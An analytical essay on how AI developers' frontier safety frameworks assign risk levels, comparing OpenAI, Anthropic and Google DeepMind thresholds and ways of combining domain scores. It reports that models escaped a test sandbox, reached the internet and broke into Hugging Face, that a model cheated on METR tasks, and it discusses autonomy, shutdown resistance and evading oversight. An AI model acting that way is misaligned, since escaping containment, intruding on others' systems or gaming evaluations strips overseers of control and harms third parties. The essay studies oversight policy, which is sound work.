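# Finer-grained, domain-specific and continuous designations of AI risk

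## What a risk designation does and what a coarse one leaves out

A risk designation is a developer's or public authority's stated judgement of how dangerous an AI model is, and it carries duties. The companies that train the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which commit them to testing each new model for a few dangerous abilities and strengthening their protections once a model has one. The standard example is helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and another is breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Most frameworks then sort models into a small number of tiers. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical.

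A scale with only a few risk levels is easy to remember and easy to tie to a rule, but it puts very different models at the same level. That is the main reason for wanting a finer system, which could include separate levels for each kind of harm, intermediate levels, scores for the protections as well as for the model, probability estimates, continuous scales, or alerts when progress speeds up. Whether any of these would be an improvement depends on what the designation is for.

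### How a test result becomes a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It then derives a capability threshold from the threat model, describing an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. In biology and chemistry, for instance, a model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors, people with only a basic technical background, meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have managed with the tools of 2021.

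OpenAI then tests the model, starting with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools. It treats even that result as a lower bound. Staff send the scores in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study by outsiders. The level is the committee's judgement based on all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, so no score decides it alone.

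The level then determines what OpenAI must do. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards in place, meaning measures that make the ability less likely to lead to harm. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate protection at that level looks like. Staff list the ways the harm could come about in the planned release, match safeguards to each, and measure how well those work. They write up the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

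Assigning a risk designation deliberately discards information. For example, results from many attempts at hacking exercises become a few percentages, then passes and fails, then a one-word designation.

Far more people see a model's risk designation than read the reports behind it. Inside the company, the designation tells engineers which controls apply. Customers notice it when those controls interfere with their use of the model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, explains that because the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex is designated High, automated monitors pick out suspicious traffic and send it to a less cyber-capable model. Regulators read designations too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) that aligns its practices with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose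 AI.

The public mostly sees only the label, sometimes stated with more certainty than the developer's own report gives it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High and was applying the label because it could not rule it out. Someone who read only the post would think the tests had shown that the model reached High.

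### Three ladders

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. The 2025 revision dropped two lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they played no part in the company's work, and kept two thresholds that, as OpenAI put it, "map to specific operational commitments". High means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. Critical means that it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI assigns a level separately for each domain, or area of possible harm. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical designation, for the cyber abilities of a model called Astra. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged controls by stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at scale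 after release.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and built it around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the 2024 version, the level numbers grade the protections. If a model reaches certain capability thresholds, Anthropic must upgrade to the ASL-3 Security Standard or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard (Anthropic, 2026). The first guards mainly against theft of the model, the second against misuse of it. Anthropic added thresholds as models improved, and in February 2026 it rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and periodic Risk Reports.

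One of Anthropic's current thresholds is about AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in a November 2026 share prospectus that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In a system card dated a day earlier, it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the designation in the prospectus applies to the company's expected course, but a reader who assumes that a designation always describes a released model would misunderstand it.

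Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Before launching a model that reaches a relevant CCL, the company conducts a safety case review, a detailed analysis meant to show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, Google extended the review to large-scale internal use. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains to catch less extreme risks sooner. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

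### Capability is not risk

All three companies set their levels mainly by capability, but people often read them as levels of risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a lethal virus or an unpatched flaw in a hospital's network. A capability is something a model can do with the hazard, such as explain how to make the virus or write code that exploits the flaw. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and safeguards change it without changing the capability. For example, the same model poses less risk on an isolated laboratory machine than as a free download.

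The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body that counts all three companies among its members, distinguishes several kinds of threshold. A risk threshold puts an explicit limit on the likelihood and size of harm. Aviation can enforce such limits, for example on the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, because it has accident data and understands how aircraft fail. AI developers have little comparable data or understanding. A capability threshold names an ability that would be unacceptable without mitigation. It is an indirect proxy for risk and misses how people will use a system, but a company can test for it now. The Forum also describes compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training, and considers them useful at best as a first filter. Outcome thresholds are set by identifying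 intolerable results and then assessing whether a model could uniquely enable one.

The Forum concludes that capability thresholds are an effective compromise. This is unsurprising, since its members had already adopted them, but its argument from missing data is good. The drawback is that a capability label describes a model without its safeguards, and even the companies lose track of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card describes the model's biology designation as "High capability" in one place and "High risk" in another. A High model with strong safeguards may well be less risky than a slightly less capable model with none.

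The duties attached to a model can also change while its capability stays the same. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### Five months at High

OpenAI's High label in cybersecurity covers two different capabilities. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI used three tests: competition puzzles written for professionals (capture-the-flag), attacks on real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench), and multi-step operations in an emulated network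 (Cyber Range). A model had to do well on all three before it could count as High, but OpenAI stressed that doing so was not sufficient proof.

OpenAI had described the preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but short of High, and later explained that it lacked the required consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests. It matched its predecessor on the puzzles and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench problems three times each, so the gap is about three attempts. On these two tests, at least, GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly stronger than its predecessor, though only GPT-5.3-Codex got the new label. Irregular, an outside tester, had a similar impression. In its *Model Evaluation*, the model did well on bounded tasks but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, and Irregular described High as "a conservative deployment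 posture".

OpenAI's later models improved, but their risk label did not change. The later GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's end-to-end attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Irregular and the institute used different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the family "a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability". Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, so OpenAI did not consider them Critical. It designated all three models High, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex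 five months before.

So the label hid both an improvement over time and the differences within one family on one day. It also hid the strength of the evidence, because a precautionary High looks the same as a well-demonstrated one.

The coarse label is defensible here because protections grew while it stayed the same. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a standard rather than a fixed list. OpenAI adapted its safeguards to each of the three models and reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. However, a reader who had only the label could not tell from it that protections needed to grow.

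Those with more information than the designation gave acted on it. OpenAI showed the GPT-5.6 models' capabilities to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI also departed from its own risk levels in August, when it responded to a security incident involving its agents by introducing new monitoring for reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations in which models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applies this requirement to models "of Sol capability or higher". High would have been the obvious threshold, but it covered models going back to February, and the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it watches. OpenAI did not explain its choice. The most likely reason is that it needed a level between High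 and Critical, had none, and used the name of a model instead.

### Five tests for a finer design

Any replacement for a scale of risk levels like this one should be judged on how finely it separates models, how reliably assessors can apply it, whether it makes clear what anyone should do, how much effort it takes to run and to read, and how easily an outsider can check it.

A finer scale helps only where the difference between models is real and would change a decision. Scoring GPT-5.2-Codex at 87 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 90 would be finer than calling both High, but not obviously better, since a difference of three attempts could be luck. By August, a scale that separated GPT-5.3-Codex from Sol would have been useful to OpenAI.

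A designation is reliable if two competent teams with the same evidence would reach the same answer, and the existing thresholds already do poorly on this. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the cyber definition of High vague and notes that the biology definition leaves open whether a model must help 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Each extra level adds another boundary that teams could judge differently. Numbers alone do not solve the problem. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety buffer of six times the scaling of a model, but after a year the company conceded that its techniques could not give the confident predictions this required.

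Some designations give information about risk without requiring any action. OpenAI's abandoned "low" and "medium" levels were of this kind, and a capability score out of 100 would be too, unless someone specified what happens at a given score. The Critical level in the 2025 framework is at the other extreme. Because there is no agreed standard of protection for it, it amounts to an order to stop.

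More risk levels in more domains mean more testing for every model and more results to read. Anthropic had promised a round of evaluations every three months, but in the first year it finished one round three days late because its teams wanted to do the work properly. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report on that model runs to 217 pages, against 14 for the ordinary model card. Thezvi, a blogger who reviews such documents at length, was glad of the detail but still often met scores he had no way to interpret.

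Outside checks are difficult even for specialists with access. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate. After excluding attempts in which the model had cheated, METR estimated 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not consider the figure robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the check was only partly independent. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from a secure environment on its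 premises, under published rules on disputes and conflicts of interest. That should make them less dependent on what a company chooses to share.

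## Separate levels for biology, cyber and AI research

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex one designation for cyber and another for biology. Most frameworks now likewise give a model a separate level for each domain rather than one overall rating.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, an AI Safety Level could describe a whole model. In October 2024, the company began grading safeguards instead, which let it aim them at specific capabilities rather than broad categories of model, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Five months later, it also stopped promising to define the next level's tests before it reached the current level, because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to one threshold and far from another, and a single overall level would not show the difference.

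A single risk level has to be set by the model's most dangerous ability, or some protections will be too weak. A model that is good at hacking and poor at biology then gets biology filters it does not need, which mostly get in the way of biologists. Separate levels avoid this problem if each domain has its own requirements, as in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A High level in biology and chemistry requires strong security and, before release, safeguards against misuse. High in cyber requires both of these and, when staff use the model on a large scale, safeguards against misalignment, in which the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. High in AI self-improvement requires only the security controls. OpenAI treats it as a milestone by which it should have made good progress on the larger investments that the Critical level will require.

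The domains are not completely separate, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets both its biology and hacking capabilities. This is presumably why OpenAI asks for the same security standard for models rated High in any of the three.

### Three lists compared

| Domain | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | Google DeepMind (framework of September 2025) |
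| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** meaningful help for novices in making known threats. **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | **Non-novel weapons:** significant help for people with basic technical training in making and deploying weapons that could cause catastrophe. **Novel weapons:** a substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need | One Critical Capability Level, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons: help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
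| Cyber | **High:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | One Critical Capability Level: help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| AI research | **High:** worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. **Critical:** fully automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress | Levels for accelerating AI research and for automating a research team's work |
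| Autonomy and loss of control | Under study, with no levels | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings: heavy reliance on the system, wide access, and moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge | Exploratory levels for deceptive reasoning |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework since 2025 | No threshold | One Critical Capability Level: can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

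These definitions can change. Google has since added its lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The table also shows that thresholds in the same domain can differ widely between companies. A model that made every researcher in a company much more productive could be High in AI research at OpenAI. Anthropic's threshold requires either that the model could replace the whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or that overall progress has sped up dramatically. That is much closer to OpenAI's Critical. The biology thresholds look more alike but use different baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in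 2021, while Anthropic suggests comparing its novel-weapons threshold with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the ability that led to OpenAI's first Critical designation, for Astra, would not by itself meet any of Anthropic's four thresholds.

OpenAI gives the most explicit criteria for adding a domain to its list. It must be able to trace a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and to measure the capability. The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe, must not have been possible with earlier tools, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off the main list because much of the expertise is classified and the company cannot study it fully outside classified settings. These weapons are arguably more dangerous than anything still on the list, and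 OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. A company may therefore leave a domain off its list because it cannot test for the danger, even if the danger is large.

Persuasion came off the main list at the same time because OpenAI judged that its harms did not fit the definition of severe. It came back a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harms that begin at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below what the Preparedness Framework counts as severe. Its domains are cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each has three tiers except manipulation, for which OpenAI has not yet set any and which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better than tests beforehand. In cyber and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical. AI research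 has no entry of its own and falls under loss of control. OpenAI therefore keeps two lists for the same models, and how a model rates on AI research depends on which list is used.

### Where to put autonomy

Autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction, is the hardest domain to place because it has two roles.

A model's autonomy can be dangerous even without an attacker. OpenAI calls the extreme case "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model can survive, copy itself, resist being shut down and acquire resources.

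Autonomy also makes the other domains more dangerous. A model that can write exploits but needs a person to choose each next step can attack only as many targets as that person has time for. If it can work for days by itself, the limit becomes how much computing power the attacker can pay for. This makes it much more dangerous at the same level of hacking skill, although its score on a test of individual exploits might not change.

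Developers who give autonomy its own score risk counting it twice, since it already appears in the definitions for other domains. OpenAI's Critical levels for biology and cyber both include doing the work "without human intervention", and a model can reach High in cyber by automating whole operations. If developers don't score autonomy separately, nobody may be responsible for noticing when it increases.

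OpenAI has classified autonomy in several ways. Its first framework had a category called Model Autonomy, which it split into three parts in 2025. Self-improvement became a domain with its own levels. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not score, because the accounts of how they lead to harm were not yet mature enough. In 2026 OpenAI also put autonomy under loss of control in its Frontier Governance Framework, where the tiers combine it with skill at deception. A Tier 2 model, for example, does expert-level work on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

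Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. A year later the company concluded that replication at the level it had first described did not need its ASL-3 protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing. In the current policy, autonomy is one part of a broader threshold about misaligned systems, which also requires that people rely heavily on the model and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still covers this threshold under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1". Anthropic has a separate threshold for automated research, as does OpenAI.

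Google DeepMind's approach in September 2025 was closest to Anthropic's. It had exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", meant as warnings that a model had started to think deceptively, and it handled the automation of AI research separately. None of the three companies has a settled scale for autonomy alone.

### Combining the levels

Even when each domain has its own level, someone eventually has to make a single decision about a model, such as whether to release it. That decision requires a rule for combining the levels, and the choice of rule can change which of two models looks more dangerous.

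Suppose a company scores models from 1 to 3 on biology, cyber and autonomy, in that order. A model called Specialist gets (2, 3, 1) because it is excellent at hacking but needs constant direction. Another model, All-rounder, gets (2, 2, 2).

| Rule | Specialist (2, 3, 1) | All-rounder (2, 2, 2) | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the highest score | 3 | 2 | Specialist ranks above All-rounder |
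| Average the scores | 2 | 2 | A tie |
| Flag if cyber and autonomy are both at least 2 | Not flagged | Flagged | Only All-rounder triggers the duty |

Taking a model's highest domain score as its overall level makes sense when each domain is a separate route to disaster and any one is enough. Being harmless in biology doesn't make a model safer in cyber. Much of OpenAI's framework works this way, since reaching Critical in any domain triggers the order to halt development. But the rule ignores breadth, so models scoring (1, 3, 1) and (3, 3, 3) get the same overall level. It also assumes that a 3 in cyber is about as serious as a 3 in biology, which nobody has shown for any current scale.

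Averaging is harder to defend because it lets a low score in one domain cancel a high score in another. It also assumes that the distances between levels are meaningful, but the levels only give an order. Level 3 is worse than level 2, but not by any known amount. If the company renamed its top level 10 instead of 3, neither model would change, yet Specialist's average would rise from 2 to about 4.3 while All-rounder's stayed at 2. The other two rules would give the same results as before.

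Of these rules, only the one requiring two scores at once accounts for how abilities interact. If the worry is a model that runs a hacking campaign by itself, All-rounder may well be more worrying than Specialist, which still needs a person. But the company must measure both abilities correctly. If its tests detect each ability 80% of the time when the model has it, and the errors are independent, they will detect both only 64% of the time. The rule is weakest when one of the two abilities has no agreed test, and in 2026 OpenAI and its critics disagreed over such a case.

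### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned that the company might have skipped safeguards its framework required. The model was High in cyber, and the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. AI Lab Watch had already pointed out that cyber is the only domain that triggers these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they apply only when high cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

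Both sides could cite the text of OpenAI's framework, which sets out each level in a table with one column for the risk and another for the safeguards. The safeguards column for High cyber lists protection against misalignment, and its only condition is large-scale internal use. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy as well as these cyber skills might get around its sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The critics applied the safeguards column as written, while OpenAI interpreted it in light of the risk column and concluded that the protection was not required for a model without long-range autonomy.

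A second passage, in the table of Research Categories, does not resolve this. The entry for long-range autonomy lists a "potential response" of requiring a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any domain. Taken literally, this goes further than the critics did, because a High rating in biology would be enough. But OpenAI could argue that the response applies only to models capable of long-range autonomy, since it appears in that row. The word "potential" also makes it unclear whether the report would be mandatory.

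The critics have the better reading, because a company that wants a duty to depend on two conditions can easily write both next to the duty. Following their reading would not have been very onerous for OpenAI. One of the arguments the framework accepts for safety against a misaligned model is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If OpenAI was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, it could have made that argument in a safeguards report, with some evidence, since the model had completed none of the scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The practical disagreement was about whether OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy or could wait until somebody showed that the model was autonomous.

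OpenAI also applied two standards of evidence to the same model. It had designated the model High in cyber as a precaution, but it wanted a demonstration of autonomy before the extra duty applied. Long-range autonomy was a Research Category, with no threshold and no agreed test that could have demonstrated it.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, said that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so it would be very hard for OpenAI to repeat its February defence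 for them. These events are only weak evidence about whether that defence was correct for GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier and weaker model.

The incident also exposed a gap that neither side's reading covers, because the disputed safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment and these models escaped during testing. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such an underestimate is especially harmful under a rule that requires two conditions, because the safeguards don't apply if the company wrongly judges either one to be unmet.

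Some experts went further and argued that the models had reached Critical in cyber, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. Johnson thought a plain reading of the definition supported this, but saw room for dispute because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development.

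OpenAI's practice has since moved away from the combination it defended in February. By November, it was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools. Tool access is much easier to establish than long-range autonomy, and engineers are unlikely to disagree about whether a model has access to tools.

### Two schemes built on combination

OpenAI added a condition on autonomy to a list of domains. Two proposals make the combination of dimensions the basis of the whole scheme.

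The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, proposes tiers based on autonomy, generality (how wide a range of tasks a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). A system's tier depends on how many of these three properties it has to a strong degree, and higher tiers place more demands on developers. A chess engine is strong only in intelligence. A capable chatbot that only answers questions is strong in generality and intelligence. If its developer turns it into an agent that can work unsupervised for long periods, it becomes strong in all three and moves to the top tier.

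This handles autonomy better than the companies' lists do, because adding autonomy to an already capable system always raises its tier. But the tier depends only on how many of the three properties are strong, so a narrow system that hacks without supervision and a chatbot that explains virology to anyone who asks get the same tier, even though they need very different safeguards. The tiers could be used to decide how much scrutiny a system gets, but not whether its developer should filter biology questions or isolate the model from the network, so they could not replace separate levels for each domain. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as strong in each property, and companies have the same difficulty with their own thresholds.

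Watson, in *Beyond Compute*, starts from a different complaint. Many rules for AI rely on the amount of computation used in training, and developers can now make a model more capable without adding to it. They can let the model reason for longer when it answers, connect it to tools, or wrap it in software that plans and checks its work, which researchers call scaffolding. Watson therefore proposes scoring a system from 0 to 10 on thirteen dimensions, multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

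Score = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (w₁₃ × s₁₃)

Here s is the score on a dimension and w is its weight. The weights add up to 100%. Emergent capabilities and autonomy have the largest weights, at 11% each. The computation needed to run the system, algorithmic efficiency and openness of the code get 9% each, while value alignment and deceptiveness get 8% each. Training computation, model size and novel hardware or architectures get 7% each. Distributed training gets 6%, and training data and scaffolding get 4% each.

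The formula is an average, so low scores on many dimensions can hide very high scores on a few. A model with the maximum score for both autonomy and deceptiveness and zero for everything else would get 1.9 out of 10, and would rank as less of a concern than a model that scored 2 on every dimension. The formula also adds alignment and deceptiveness with the same sign, so assessors would have to score alignment in reverse to keep a better-aligned model from looking worse.

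The dimensions also mix a model's abilities with the way its developer built and released it. Going from closed to fully open code can raise the score by up to 0.9 points, almost as much as the 1.1 for going from no autonomy to the maximum. Biology and cyber have no dimensions of their own, so a model that could help design a weapon would score mainly under emergent capabilities. Watson argues against relying on computation because abilities can grow without it, but scaffolding has little more than half the weight of training computation.

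## Intermediate levels within one domain

Separate levels for biology, cyber and AI research still group very different models together within each domain. For example, OpenAI's High level in cyber covered both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. The obvious remedy is to add levels between the existing ones.

A new level needs a description of what models at that level can do, a test that distinguishes them from models at the levels above and below, and a duty that takes effect at that level. Without a description, two teams will put the same model at different levels. Without a test, staff assign the level by impression, and without a duty, nobody in the company has much reason to assign it correctly. Most schemes from companies and researchers are weakest on the test.

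### The levels OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's first framework had four levels, so a model could be rated Low or Medium long before it was rated High. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the scale to two levels and tied each to an action.

In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels. He granted that they made little difference inside OpenAI, because any model it built would be at least Low in every category, any decent model was by then at least Medium, and everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released. But the four levels gave outsiders a scale, which he read as running from 0 (no danger at all) to 4 (Critical). He had used it to score GPT-4-Turbo, from November 2023, at 2.1 for cyber, 1.7 with a question mark for weapons, 1.5 for persuasion, 1.8 for autonomy and 2.2 for "unknown unknowns".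 Under the new scale, readers can learn from OpenAI's designation only that such a model is below High, not how far below.

The Medium level also defined what OpenAI considered acceptable risk, a function its argument does not account for. Under the first framework, OpenAI could not release a model while its risk remained High, so safeguards had to bring the risk down to Medium. The later standard, that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, requires much the same thing, as Mowshowitz himself says, but it is no longer tied to a level on a scale that outsiders can see.

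Still, his decimals show how easily a scale can imply more precision than the evidence supports. He described the weapons score in words as "Low/Medium but not enough information". The difference between 1.7 and 1.8 was a matter of feel, and OpenAI would have struggled to defend it in a published report. A developer that wants to help outsiders compare models can do most of that by publishing results from the same tests for each release, without a label.

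### Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels

A year after OpenAI shortened its scale, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). TCLs mark lower levels of capability and concern "significant" harm, while CCLs concern "severe" harm.

Google has defined only two TCLs. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it is good enough at learning and using facts about its own deployment, and at evading basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. This level largely overlaps with the exploratory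 levels for deceptive reasoning in the September 2025 version. Google has no TCL for cyber or manipulation, though it may add more TCLs as its threat models develop.

| | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domains | Weapons; stealth and situational awareness | Weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research |
| Early-warning tests of how close a model is | Yes | Yes |
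| Alert threshold, which prompts closer testing and does not label the model | No | Yes |
| Assessment of residual risk before outside release | Yes | Yes, with a safety case |
| Recommended security against theft of the weights | None; Google judges what is adequate | Level 2+ for misuse, 3 or 4 for AI research |
| Telling governments | No stated aim | Google aims to, if the risk to public safety is material and unmitigated |

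The security levels in the table come from RAND, a research organisation, and grade protections by how capable a thief they are meant to stop.

Once a model reaches the weapons TCL, Google must build safeguards, test how well they hold up, and have an internal body accept the remaining risk before outside release. Google may consider how widely it will release the model and whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. For stealth, Google must also repeat the assessment periodically and include high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

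The weapons TCL and CCL are hard to test for separately because they concern the same actors and the same kind of help, and differ only in how much harm results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on a blog by staff of the AI policy research institute GovAI, welcomes the new levels but criticizes Google for not explaining what separates significant from severe harm in practice. Testing how well a model answers laboratory questions cannot settle this, because the answers do not show how many people would be harmed. Google would need to build separate tests for each level around different scenarios, such as a small local attack for the lower level and a self-spreading pathogen for the higher one.

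The same reviewer found the stealth level "notably vague" and could not tell which evaluations would determine whether it had been reached, although it is arguably the more important of the two. The level is also easy to reach as worded, since it applies whenever Google cannot rule the danger out.

Google added no level in cyber, which is odd because hacking is the domain where testers can most easily set tasks of graded difficulty and count how many a model solves. OpenAI also seems to have needed an added level there, since it named Sol in its monitoring rule instead. Google did add a level in the weapons domain, which is much harder to test.

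### Between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2, differ in almost every respect. CB-1 concerns people with basic training and weapons that already exist. A CB-2 team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Its new weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and the model replaces a specialist who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

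Anthropic's commitments at CB-1 and CB-2 differ less than its descriptions of the two levels. At CB-1, it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that screen for weapons questions, exemptions for trusted users, and a search for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. At CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. The biggest increase is in the recommendations for the whole industry, which call for roughly RAND's security level 4 at CB-2, but Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

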